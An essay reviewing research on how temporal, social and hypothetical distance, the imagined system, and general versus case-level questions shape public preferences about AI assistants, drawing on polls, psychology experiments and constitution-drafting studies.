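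In four experiments, Rogers and Bazerman (*Future lock-in*, 2008) found that people choose "should" options more often when the choice will take effect later. In one design, described in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware Commitment*, participants read about public programmes, including one about petrol prices, and rated how much they thought they should support each one and how much they wanted to. They then said how strongly they supported or opposed it. Support was higher among those told that the programme would start in the distant future, for instance in two years, than among those told that it would start as soon as possible.

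This fits construal level theory, but a delay changes more than psychological distance. A driver with two years' notice of higher petrol prices can move closer to work or buy a smaller car, so the later policy costs her less. A similar study of AI could ask people to choose assistant settings that take effect next month. They might well choose a more candid assistant than they would for tonight. This would be a cleaner test of distance because they would gain little from the notice.

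Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012), in *Idealistic advice and pragmatic choice*, also found in six studies that people favour idealistic options over practical ones more when advising others than when choosing for themselves. The difference also appeared in two studies of real decisions with consequences. They explain it by social distance, arguing that advisers are further from the problem, so they think about it more abstractly and give more weight to ideals. One study suggested that advisers don't spontaneously consider what they would choose for themselves.

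However, an adviser doesn't have to live with the decision. If a friend urges the café owner to use the most critical assistant available, the owner will be the one who loses a weekend redoing her figures. To show that the cause is distance rather than freedom from the consequences, a study would have to give advisers a share of the consequences, or compare advice to a close friend with advice to a stranger, since the adviser escapes the consequences in both cases. The people who ranked replies for OpenAI's collective alignment project were in an adviser's position, because the prompts came from a hypothetical user. Whichever explanation is right, we should expect their rankings to be somewhat more idealistic than the same people's choices about their own business plans.

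### Imagined choices and real ones

Likelihood is the fourth kind of distance, and a hypothetical choice is an extreme case of it. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice would receive an electric shock unless they redirected it to a single mouse in another cage. The shock was fake, but participants did not know this. People were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse when they only imagined the situation as when they faced it. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did when they faced the choice.

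This result supports the theory if "do no harm" is the high-level principle, since people followed it more often in the distant, imagined case. But "save as many as you can" is also a principle, and people followed that one more often in the real case. Unless a researcher decides beforehand which principle is the high-level one, either result would fit the theory.

A real choice also differs from an imagined one in many ways besides likelihood. The participants in front of the cages could see the animals, and they had to live with the outcome. *What we say and what we do* (2012) found that real moral choices could sharply contradict hypothetical ones, but that adding contextual information to the hypothetical version brought people's answers closer to what they actually did. The choice was still just as hypothetical, so likelihood alone can't explain the original gap.

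The strangeness of a scenario may also matter. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* discusses the possibility that bizarre scenarios prompt ways of thinking that people don't use in everyday life. Strangeness can't be the full explanation, because the paper also cites research in which people gave the usual pattern of answers when the harm was a lost job or damaged property instead of a death. Still, many questions about AI describe an event that is both unlikely and strange, such as a machine having to decide whether to disobey its makers. If someone's answer to such a question differs from what she would want in practice, the unlikelihood of the event is only one of several possible reasons.

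### Present bias

There is a rival explanation for many of these results, and it does not involve abstraction. Present bias is an extra preference for rewards that arrive at once. A common formula for it is

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what a reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay in days, V is how much the person values the reward when judging it, and k sets how quickly V falls with delay.

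Suppose encouragement is worth 4 to the café owner and arrives the moment she reads the reply. Candour is worth 10 but arrives two days later, when she has corrected her rent estimate. Let k be 1 per day.

| When she judges | Encouragement | Candour | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the evening itself | 4 ÷ (1 + 0) = 4 | 10 ÷ (1 + 2) = 3.3 | Encouragement |
| Ten days before | 4 ÷ (1 + 10) = 0.36 | 10 ÷ (1 + 12) = 0.77 | Candour |

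Her preference reverses even though neither reward changes and she pictures both replies the same way throughout. The switch comes eight hours before she reads the reply, when she values each option at 3. The reversal depends on the shape of the formula. If rewards instead lost a fixed 40% of their value each day, encouragement would lead by 4 to 3.6 on the evening itself and by the same ratio at any earlier time, so her preference would not reverse.

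The example works only if the café owner is very impatient. When k is 1, a reward loses half its value if it is delayed by a day, as if she were indifferent between £50 now and £100 tomorrow. If k were below 0.75, she would prefer candour even on the evening itself. People may be that impatient about praise even if they aren't about money, but somebody would have to measure it.

Present bias and construal level theory both predict that she will want candour from afar and comfort up close, so observing that pattern can't decide between them. Other data could:

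- **Rewards that arrive together.** If she is about to sign the lease, candour pays off that same evening. Present bias then predicts the same preference at every distance, while construal level theory still predicts that candour will gain ground as the evening gets further away.
- **Rewards in the opposite order.** Suppose one reply tells her at once whether the café is worth opening, and the other gives her a template that will save her hours of typing in two days. With distance, present bias should favour the template, because it pays off later. Construal level theory should favour the verdict on the café, because it concerns the purpose of the plan.
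- **Distance without delay.** A café in another country, or an exercise in abstract thinking, leaves the timing of rewards alone. If either changed her preference, present bias could not be the reason.
- **Very long horizons.** In the worked example, she values candour 2.1 times as much as encouragement from ten days away, and about 2.5 times as much from either one year or ten years away. Under present bias, a question about next year and a question about 2036 should therefore get practically the same answer.

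In the Tel Aviv experiment described earlier, students would have experienced an assignment's difficulty and its interest in the same week, so present bias gives little reason for their preference to switch. Nor does it explain the moral judgments about flags and dogs, because the judge gets no reward. But the petrol policy's costs come before its benefits, as Milkman and colleagues' definition of a "should" option implies, so present bias explains that result at least as well as abstraction does. Since distance in time has such a small effect on abstraction, present bias is probably the better first guess when one option's benefits come sooner than the other's.

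### Experiments with AI tools

A few experiments have varied psychological distance while people used AI. In *Understanding How Psychological Distance Influences User Preferences in Conversational versus Web Search*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked 128 Americans to plan a week's holiday, first with an ordinary web search and then with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The near and far versions of the task differed in one of four ways: whether the trip was next week or next year, in a nearby or faraway country, for a close friend or a stranger from an online forum, and already booked or only a possibility. Participants then said which tool they would choose for similar tasks.

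| Kind of distance | Chose the chatbot, near | Chose the chatbot, far |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56% | 88% |
| Space | 75% | 88% |
| Social | 75% | 81% |
| Likelihood | 75% | 94% |

Across all four kinds of distance, about 70% of people chose the chatbot for near trips and 88% for far ones, a statistically significant difference. Within each kind, the near and far percentages are each based on only 16 people, so one person accounts for about 6 percentage points and the differences between kinds mean little.

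The design is stronger than a comparison between a poll and product data, because all participants used the same two systems for the same sort of task. They all used web search first, so the order can't easily explain a gap between the near and far groups. But the spatial-distance task changed more than distance. The near group searched the web for Mexico and asked the chatbot about Cuba, while the far group had Egypt and Sudan. The chatbot's credibility was almost the same in both groups, at 75 and 76 out of 100, but web search's credibility fell from 83 in the near group to 71 in the far group. Perhaps participants trusted the pages they found about Egypt less than those about Mexico.

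Yang and colleagues think that distant tasks call for an overview, which a chatbot supplies, and near tasks for details, which web pages supply. They tested this more directly in their next experiment, in *Fit Matters* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), by giving 464 Americans a ready-made reply in an imitation of ChatGPT. The reply was either an overview of about 100 words or a detailed text of about 300 words with opening hours, prices and addresses, and half of the replies included a map or photographs. The trip varied either in time (next week or next year) or in place (Mexico or Thailand). Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would prefer to get travel information in that format.

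| Reply | Near trip | Far trip |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | 2.54 | 3.11 |
| Details | 3.66 | 3.08 |

When the level of detail matched the distance, people also enjoyed the reply more (d = 0.63) and found it more useful (d = 0.45). Greater distance weakened their preference for detail but did not make them prefer the overview. They clearly favoured the detailed reply for near trips and rated the two about equally for far trips. Even for far trips, they rated the detailed reply slightly more useful (4.74 vs. 4.48 out of 7).

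Abstract thinking is only one possible reason. Another is sensible planning, since opening hours are less useful to someone who leaves next year than to someone who leaves next week, because they will have to be checked again. Planning would produce a larger effect than the tiny shift in abstraction found in the multi-lab replication. It is a weaker explanation for the Thailand and Mexico results, because both trips were a month away, so the date can't be the whole explanation.

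These two experiments show that distance can change which AI tool or format people like, but not that it changes their values, since neither measured whether people wanted an assistant to be candid, cautious or fair. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to think about an AI system in either the near or the distant future and then measured the values they wanted it to have. The closest evidence comes from research on moral judgment, where moving an act from tomorrow to next year had no consistent effect on people's average judgments.

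An experiment of that kind would face a complication, because changing only the date in the question might also change the system people imagine. Kim and Duhachek, in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020), argue that people see artificial agents as having no goals of their own, and so think about how such an agent does things rather than why. In experiments with 1,668 people in total, persuasive messages from artificial agents worked better when they dealt with concrete, "how" features than with abstract, "why" features. The effect depended on whether the agent could learn from its environment, an ability that conflicts with the ordinary idea of a machine. A respondent who hears "an assistant in 2036" may well picture a machine that learns and pursues aims, and may therefore think about it more abstractly.

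## Imagined future systems and products in use

Suppose a man tells a pollster that officials should approve every decision of an AI system that helps run the country, and that evening he lets a writing assistant change his emails without asking him. He would presumably want tighter control of the government system even if both were already on his phone, because it could raise his taxes. The difference between the systems is enough to explain his preferences without appealing to distance or abstract thinking.

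Two answers about what people want from AI conflict only if they concern systems with the same abilities doing the same job. When a question mentions only "AI", respondents have to assume both the abilities and the job. Setting the question in the distant future can change their answers just by changing what they assume.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, while 73% would let it help them at least a little with daily tasks. Pew asked only half the sample about governing, but if that half was typical, at least 33% of US adults hold both views, because the two shares add up to 133%.

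### Two polls that seemed to disagree

In 2025 the polling company Ipsos found that 42% of Americans said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% said the reverse. In Pew's survey, 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned. Second Raven tried to explain the conflict in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article based on its own polling.

The wording of the questions is part of the explanation. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more excited, more concerned or equally both, and 38% chose "equally". Someone can be nervous about a product and still think it does more good than harm. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also reports that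 almost as many people call themselves excited about AI as nervous, and that these are often the same people.

Second Raven thought respondents were also answering about different things. On October 30, 2025, it asked 500 US adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, but others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers, medical tools or something futuristic they had never used. They also differed in whose benefits and drawbacks they had considered.

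| What respondents had considered | More benefits | More drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on individuals only | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

About 36% were in the second group. If everyone else was in the first, overall agreement should be 51% and disagreement 20%, which is very close to what Second Raven found. Suppose a different introduction to the survey led 80% of people to consider society and answer like the second group. Agreement would fall to 37% and disagreement rise to 33%, although nobody had changed their mind about AI's effects on individuals or society.

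That calculation assumes that thinking about society makes people more negative. But Second Raven did not randomly assign anyone to think about society, and its interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify that answer. The result also leaves much of the original puzzle unsolved, because Second Raven does not explain why its 20% disagreement is half of what Ipsos found with the same statement. Second Raven also has a stake in the conclusion that ordinary polls fall short, since it recommends the kind of interviews it conducts.

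In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults directly how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). For society, 40% expected a bad effect and 16% a good one. For themselves, 31% expected a bad effect and 23% a good one. Both questions covered the same period, so timing can't explain the difference.

Among Pew's respondents, the positive share minus the negative share is −24 points for society and −8 for themselves, a gap of 16 points. Between Second Raven's two groups, the gap is 60 points (62% positive and 10% negative in one, 31% and 39% in the other). The questions differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but I expect much of the larger one to come from who ended up in each group. The individual and societal frames do seem to affect answers, but by much less than the 60-point gap suggests.

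### What comes to mind at the word "AI"

The Pew Research Center's (2025) questionnaire describes AI broadly, as something built to learn tasks that people usually do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. This description covers both a phone that transcribes voicemail and a machine that could run a government ministry.

The meaning of the word also changes between surveys. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and 52% in August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). We can't tell from the trend alone whether people became more worried about the systems they already had in mind, or stopped thinking of speech recognition and started thinking of chatbots.

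Few people seem to think first of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked half the sample to explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who saw high risks, 22% said that AI makes people dependent or lazy, while 9% mentioned AI taking over. A few more may have been thinking of superintelligence when they gave another reason, such as job losses. So pollsters who ask about superintelligence are raising a topic that few respondents would have brought up themselves. If most respondents wanted to ban it, we could not infer that they wanted stricter chatbots.

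Pew's questions about the course of AI and about everyday use also get very different answers:

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| The speed at which AI is advancing (February 2026) | 63% "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly", 16% not sure |
| Whether AI will "ever get to a point where you would trust it" with important decisions (June 2025) | 13% yes, 54% no, 33% not sure |
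| Willingness to "let artificial intelligence (AI) assist you with your day-to-day tasks" (June 2025) | 13% a lot, 60% a little, 27% not at all |
| Effect of chatbots on their own productivity (February 2026) | 30% helps, 5% hurts, 14% neither, 51% don't use chatbots |

About 61% of people who use chatbots say the chatbots make them more productive, and 10% say the opposite. Someone in that 61% can still say that AI is advancing too quickly, because the first answer is about a product they use and the second is about where the technology is going. None of these questions covers whether users want a more restricted assistant, though a developer who read only the answers about speed might conclude that they do.

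### Naming the use

Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by describing a particular use. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to rate how acceptable such uses were, from 1 to 7. Each person rated 12 of the 100 descriptions. Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy.

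Differences between the descriptions accounted for about 37% of the variance (a measure of spread) in individual acceptability ratings. By comparison, the effect of time on abstraction in the multi-lab replication, a d of 0.08, accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance. The comparison is rough, because acceptability and abstraction are different outcomes and because Eriksson and colleagues chose a very wide range of uses. Still, changing the system can clearly change answers far more than changing the date is likely to.

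Imagined systems don't always make people more cautious. Participants were much more willing to accept a futuristic scenario, in which an organisation shuts down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (rated 5.24), than the everyday behaviour of being consistently rude to a voice assistant such as Siri (2.82).

Eriksson and colleagues could predict most of the differences between average acceptability ratings from five perceived qualities: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. When they left out each description in turn and predicted its rating from the other 99, the five qualities explained 91% of the variance. The same people had rated both the qualities and the acceptability, so some may have called a use risky because they disliked it. In a stricter analysis that gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected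 it, the figure was 47%. Even the lower figure suggests that people will answer more restrictively when a question makes a system seem riskier or less honest, whatever date the question mentions.

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people whether developers should build AI systems for five jobs that AI might take over. Converted from the scale in the paper, 83% said yes to an IT support specialist and 38% said yes to an elementary school teacher. Respondents had only a short description of each system, so both were at a similar psychological distance. The gap of 45 percentage points therefore comes from the job and what people think it requires. One participant objected to the teacher, saying that people need human contact to learn properly.

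People can disagree even when a use is named. Second Raven cites a finding that 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs, and suggests that the two groups may be thinking about different things. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 statements from the same list of 71. On a scale from −100 to 100, the public rated these developments −20 on average and the experts rated them −4. So a gap remains when the topic is the same, although a statement of four or five words still leaves people to imagine many of the details.

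Brauner and colleagues also found that the public's average expectations varied less from one statement to another than the experts' did, and took this as a sign that experts have a more differentiated view. I'm not sure the data show this. Each statement received about 230 ratings from the public but only about 25 from experts, and averages of small groups vary more by chance. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, also points out that the data are from early 2023. Most respondents can have had little experience of chatbots at that time.

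They asked separately how likely each development was within ten years and, "assuming this development comes true", whether it would be positive or negative. Among the public, people who thought the developments more likely judged them no better or worse on average (a correlation of 0.04). This is some evidence that distance in likelihood does not by itself make people like a development more or less. However, the correlation among experts was 0.39, and likelihood and judgment could still be related for particular developments.

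### Exposure to automated decisions

People may also picture a system differently once they have come across a similar one. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, asked Americans whether humans or computers should make various decisions, including criminal sentences and the choice of advertisements. In one survey of 98 people, those more familiar with computers making a given decision were more willing to leave it to a computer in 16 of 18 scenarios. In a second survey of 100 people, this held clearly in only 7 of the 18. Whether a human could override the computer made no significant difference, even though people often say they want human control.

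To test whether exposure causes acceptance, Kramer and colleagues used kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. Participants said whether a human or a computer should run an exchange, read a short article about the process, and answered again. Across two experiments with 177 people, answers moved towards computers by an average of 0.49 points on a 5-point scale. Everyone read some version of the article, so there was no comparison group that hadn't read it. But answers about other decisions moved much less, which makes it unlikely that people were becoming more favorable to computers in general.

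A further experiment with 154 people suggests why the article worked. Some participants imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already ran kidney exchanges, and their answers moved 0.78 points towards computers. Others also imagined hearing that there was not yet enough data to tell whether computers did it better than humans, and their answers moved 0.29 points towards humans. Kramer and colleagues suggest that people normally treat a system's use as a sign that it works. If so, exposure changes answers at least partly by changing how competent people imagine the machine to be, and their values may stay the same.

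Newer studies also find that people with more experience of AI tend to be more accepting of it. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between people's general experience with AI and how acceptable they found its uses. For experience with a specific personal use, the typical correlation was 0.34. Mun and colleagues found that frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, while people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting. These studies can't show which causes which, since people who find a use acceptable are presumably more likely to try it.

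Americans' concern about AI has not fallen as chatbots have spread, which suggests that using AI does not make people more comfortable with AI in general. The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026 (Pew changed the question slightly), while the share who were mainly concerned about AI went from 51% to 52%. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young adults' concern has continued to rise.

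These findings are compatible if exposure mostly affects opinions about what people were exposed to. A student who uses a chatbot every day learns how well it summarizes a chapter, but not whether there will be a job for her when she graduates. She may worry more about that if the summaries are good.

People who accept AI may still want restrictions on it. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed about 1,800 people in Germany and about 1,800 in the United States about how developers should adjust what AI systems produce. The Americans used AI more and gave more support to all four goals in the survey, including accuracy and safety. The two countries differ in many other ways, but we shouldn't assume that experienced users will ask for fewer restrictions.

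### Asking about a system that does not exist

Superintelligence is a hard case because respondents can't know what it would be able to do, and their guesses may change within months as new models come out. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who said they would never trust AI with important decisions fell from 63% to 54%, and the share who were unsure rose from 23% to 33%. The share who said they would trust it one day stayed at 13%.

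Suppose a pollster asks whether a future AI should approve building permits without a human check, but doesn't say how accurate the AI would be. Suppose also that 80% of people would allow this if the system made fewer mistakes than officials do, and 20% would allow it if the system made more. If 30% of respondents picture the better system and the rest picture the worse one, 38% will say yes. If a year of impressive product launches raises the share picturing the better system to 70%, 62% will say yes. Support will have risen by 24 points even though what people want from either system hasn't changed.

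The pollster could describe the system instead. In an October 2026 poll, Epoch AI (2026), a research group, told 2,015 Americans at the start that "AI service" meant products such as ChatGPT and Claude. That works well for questions about current use, but a product's abilities can change quickly while its name stays the same. The ChatGPT of 2026 is a very different system from the ChatGPT of 2023. For a system that nobody has built, the pollster would have to state its abilities and limits, including how often it makes mistakes, whether it can act without permission, and whether anyone can switch it off. Respondents may not believe her. The kidney experiment also suggests that leaving anything out is risky, because people fill gaps with their own inferences, and mentioning a gap can move their answers in the opposite direction.

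A third approach is to ask people what would change their answer. Mun and colleagues had participants follow each verdict by completing a sentence about when they would change their minds, such as "should not be developed if…". About half of the answers mentioned how well the system worked. One person would accept an AI that interviews applicants for government support if it only screened applications and left the decisions to someone else. Such an answer stays useful when the technology changes, because a developer can check whether a new system meets the condition without running another poll. It is less useful if people name conditions on the spot that they would drop or tighten once they saw the system at work. I still think this approach is the best of the three for superintelligence, because respondents don't have to guess what the machine will be like.

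None of these approaches fully separates the system from its distance. A pollster can ask about using an existing assistant tonight and next month while keeping the product the same, but she can't do that with superintelligence. Asking people to suppose that it exists today brings it closer in time, but it remains hypothetical, and so distant in likelihood. She can compare two imagined systems at the same distance, as Mun and colleagues did, and she can compare one real product at two dates. The first kind of comparison has produced a gap of 45 percentage points. No one has yet made the second for the values people want an assistant to have, but the weak effects of time on abstraction and on average moral judgments give little reason to expect a gap of that size. When people want stricter rules for future AI than for their chatbot, it is most likely because they are thinking of a more dangerous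 machine.

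## General principles and judgments of single replies

A question can be more or less general even when the date and the AI system stay the same. The café owner might tell a pollster that her assistant should be honest and, a minute later, pick the less honest of two replies it has just written for her. A more distant date or a more dangerous system can't explain the conflict, since neither changed. Her first answer is a general principle, a rule for AI behaviour stated without a particular case, and her second is a case judgment, a verdict on one situation or one reply. Philosophers found people giving conflicting answers of these two kinds years before anyone asked about chatbots.

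### Bill in Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe described to students an imaginary Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked some of the students whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. They told other students about Bill, a man in Universe A who falls for his secretary and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

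The two majority answers contradict each other, because if nobody in Universe A can be responsible, then Bill can't be. Each student answered only one of the questions, so no student had to contradict herself. But Nichols and Knobe assigned the questions at random, so if seeing both would not have changed anyone's answers, at least roughly 58% of the students held both views.

Philosophers disagree about which answer is the mistake. Nichols and Knobe leaned towards thinking the verdict about Bill was. In a second experiment, 64% held a rapist in Universe A responsible but only 23% held a tax cheat responsible. They took this to suggest that strong emotion stops people from applying their own theory of responsibility. A 2014 meta-analysis by Feltz and Cova counts against this explanation, because it found that emotion has little influence on judgments about free will. Sinnott-Armstrong argued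 in *Abstract + Concrete = Paradox* (2008) that the clash between abstract and concrete thinking also underlies other philosophical puzzles, and that neither kind of thinking is automatically right. For example, many people agree that you don't know something unless you can rule out every way of being wrong, but still insist that they know where they parked.

The principle "an assistant should be honest" leaves room for exceptions, unlike the question about Universe A. Someone who accepts the principle but prefers a gentle half-truth for a grieving widow may have always understood it to allow such exceptions. A general question may also lead people to think abstractly, as direct instructions to do so seem to.

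### Rules from choices and rules from statements

The closest evidence on AI comes from *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), which sought a way to draft constitutions from large amounts of public input. It distinguishes contextual principles, which come from people's experience with actual replies, from general principles, which come from concerns people already have about what an AI might do. Both are written as rules that don't refer to a particular case. For example, "Directly answer the user's specific request" is a contextual principle because it comes from people's choices between replies.

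A choice between two replies does not show what rule the annotator followed. In one example, a user writes that he has a flurk in his glooben. The first reply tells him that the chatbot doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks him to rephrase in English. The second, which is longer, asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the second, writing that the first sounded a little snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, a researcher might conclude that people like detail.

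Bell and colleagues therefore used people's written reasons as well as their choices. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites people's reasons and statements as short principles. The reasons come from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators chose between two replies and explained why. The statements come from PRISM, a study in which people described how an AI should behave before they talked to the study's chatbots.
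2. Software groups the principles that have similar meanings.
3. A language model sums up the most typical principles in each group as a single one.
4. Software scores these summaries and keeps the best five from each source.

The score for a contextual principle measures how well it predicts the annotators' choices. A language model decides which reply in each pair fits the principle better, or marks the principle as irrelevant to that pair. Then

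score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalizes principles that rarely apply. For example, a style principle that is relevant to 91 pairs and predicts the choice correctly in 60 of them scores 0.6. A safety principle that is relevant to only 3 pairs and predicts all of them correctly scores 0.25. General principles have no choices to predict, so their score depends on how similar the statements in a group are.

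The team also searched both sources for keywords on six themes. The table gives the share of texts that contained at least one keyword.

| Theme | Reasons for preferring a reply | General statements about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

People who described AI in general mentioned tone about seven times as often as people who explained a choice, and fairness about sixteen times as often. Only directness came up more often in the explanations.

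This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because the datasets also differ in their participants and tasks. The wording of the tasks could explain much of the difference in tone. PRISM asked for the "characteristics, personality traits or features" that an AI should show, and a question about personality will get answers about politeness. It also invited people to name content they didn't want to see, which brings safety to mind. Annotators explaining why one reply about tax returns is better than another aren't prompted to think about either topic.

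Keyword counts are also crude. The list for safety includes "safe", "danger" and "illegal", and a match doesn't show whether the person wanted more caution or less. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded the 1,500 PRISM statements by hand. They found that 21% asked for protection from danger, about twice the share in the keyword count, and 49% asked for truthfulness, compared with 33% for factuality in the keyword count. Hand coding takes judgment too, and two coders agreed only moderately. Without similar coding of the annotators' reasons, it's hard to say whether the true gaps are larger or smaller than those in the table.

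### What a choice between replies can't reveal

There is still good reason to expect such a gap. Bell and colleagues argue that people's choices between replies seldom show that they care about a value the model already satisfies, or about a danger that rarely arises. For example, if both replies are polite, people can't choose between them based on whether they are polite.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 people each compare 20 pairs of replies, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Of the 20,000 comparisons, 20 will involve dangerous prompts. If the model handles such prompts safely 95% of the time, the two replies will differ in safety in only 9.5% of those 20 comparisons. So only about 2 of the 20,000 choices would show anything about how much people value safety, even if all 1,000 people considered it the most important value. A developer who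 looked only at the choices might think that people care about little besides clarity and detail.

By this argument, general statements and case judgments can produce different lists of values even if nobody's values change between the two questions. The argument is therefore an alternative to any explanation based on abstract thinking.

General statements might also miss some of what people want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that people who write whatever comes to mind probably leave out things they take for granted. But 22% of the PRISM statements included a request for politeness, which surprised the researchers because chatbots are already polite. People can at least ask for something they already have, whereas a choice between two polite replies can't show that they want politeness.

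### Ten rules together and one at a time

Bell and colleagues showed 51 Americans two constitutions of ten principles each. One was the resulting mixture of contextual and general principles. The other came from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from choices alone, so all ten were contextual. Participants preferred the mixed constitution for themselves by 41 to 10, and by almost the same margin for the whole US population. They judged it better grounded morally by 43 to 2, with 6 ties.

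Everyone who gave safety, ethics or fairness as a reason chose the mixed constitution. The paper's text reports 70 such answers, but its theme counts add up to only 48. Of the 20 answers that favoured the other constitution, 10 said it would lead to more direct replies.

Another 50 people rated six principles each, one at a time. Personal agreement averaged 4.44 out of 5 for the mixed constitution's principles and 4.57 for the contextual principles. The mixed constitution's principles also scored slightly lower on each of the eight other measures. The text reports a significant difference on only one measure, but the published intervals exclude zero for two, fairness and resistance to distortion. "Directly answer the user's specific request" got the highest overall score of the 20 principles, while the one about acting impartially and without bias came eighteenth. Each principle had only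 about 15 raters, so the exact order means little.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people can see what a list leaves out, especially when they compare it with another list. Someone who rates "Maintain clear, focused structure and readability" by itself has no reason to complain that it doesn't mention harm, but she does have a reason when she sees it among nine other principles about clarity and detail, next to a constitution that forbids harmful information.

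The 41 to 10 vote doesn't show that people prefer general principles to contextual ones. The mixed constitution drew on written reasons as well as general statements, and the other drew on neither, so either addition could explain the result. Participants in both surveys were also judging written rules, not replies.

The team trained a small language model on each constitution and tested both models with 100 prompts. They had researchers read the replies because the prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of replies from the model trained on contextual principles and 11% of replies from the other model. The two models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias. Based on this one comparison, the source of a constitution may matter a good deal for dangerous questions but little for ordinary ones.

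### The same people, asked both ways

PRISM allows a better comparison, because the same people stated general principles and judged single replies in a session of about 70 minutes. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants wrote their general statements and then rated how important it was for an AI language model to be factual, safe, creative and so on. Each participant then had about six conversations with chatbots. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". After each conversation, they rated how much each quality had mattered when they chose their favourite reply.

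Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the data from 1,396 of these people. The average ratings, on scales of about 0 to 100, were as follows:

| Quality | Importance in general | Importance for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 |
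| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, with helpfulness, factuality and good writing in the top three places and safety fourth. The only large exception is the last row, probably because of the study's design. Two thirds of the conversations were supposed to be about the participant's values or a controversial topic, and the average excluded cases where people answered "not applicable" because values had nothing to do with their choice. So on average, these participants did not give up safety or accuracy for something else when they went from stating general principles to judging single replies.

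The match is much weaker for individuals. People who rated a quality as especially important in the survey were not much more likely than others to say that it had decided their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may find it hard to describe their preferences outside a conversation, or they may say what they think researchers want to hear. None of the replies may have met their standards, or the topic may never have raised the issue. For example, someone who cares a great deal about safety may have no reason to consider it when comparing four soup recipes.

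Reported reasons may be inaccurate, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities matched the ratings they gave to replies. They first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. People who gave a quality higher priority did not clearly give higher ratings to replies that had more of it by this measure. But most of these measures were poor. For instance, people did not see replies with more cautious phrases as safer. When the team instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the reply, they found that people who prioritized a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it.

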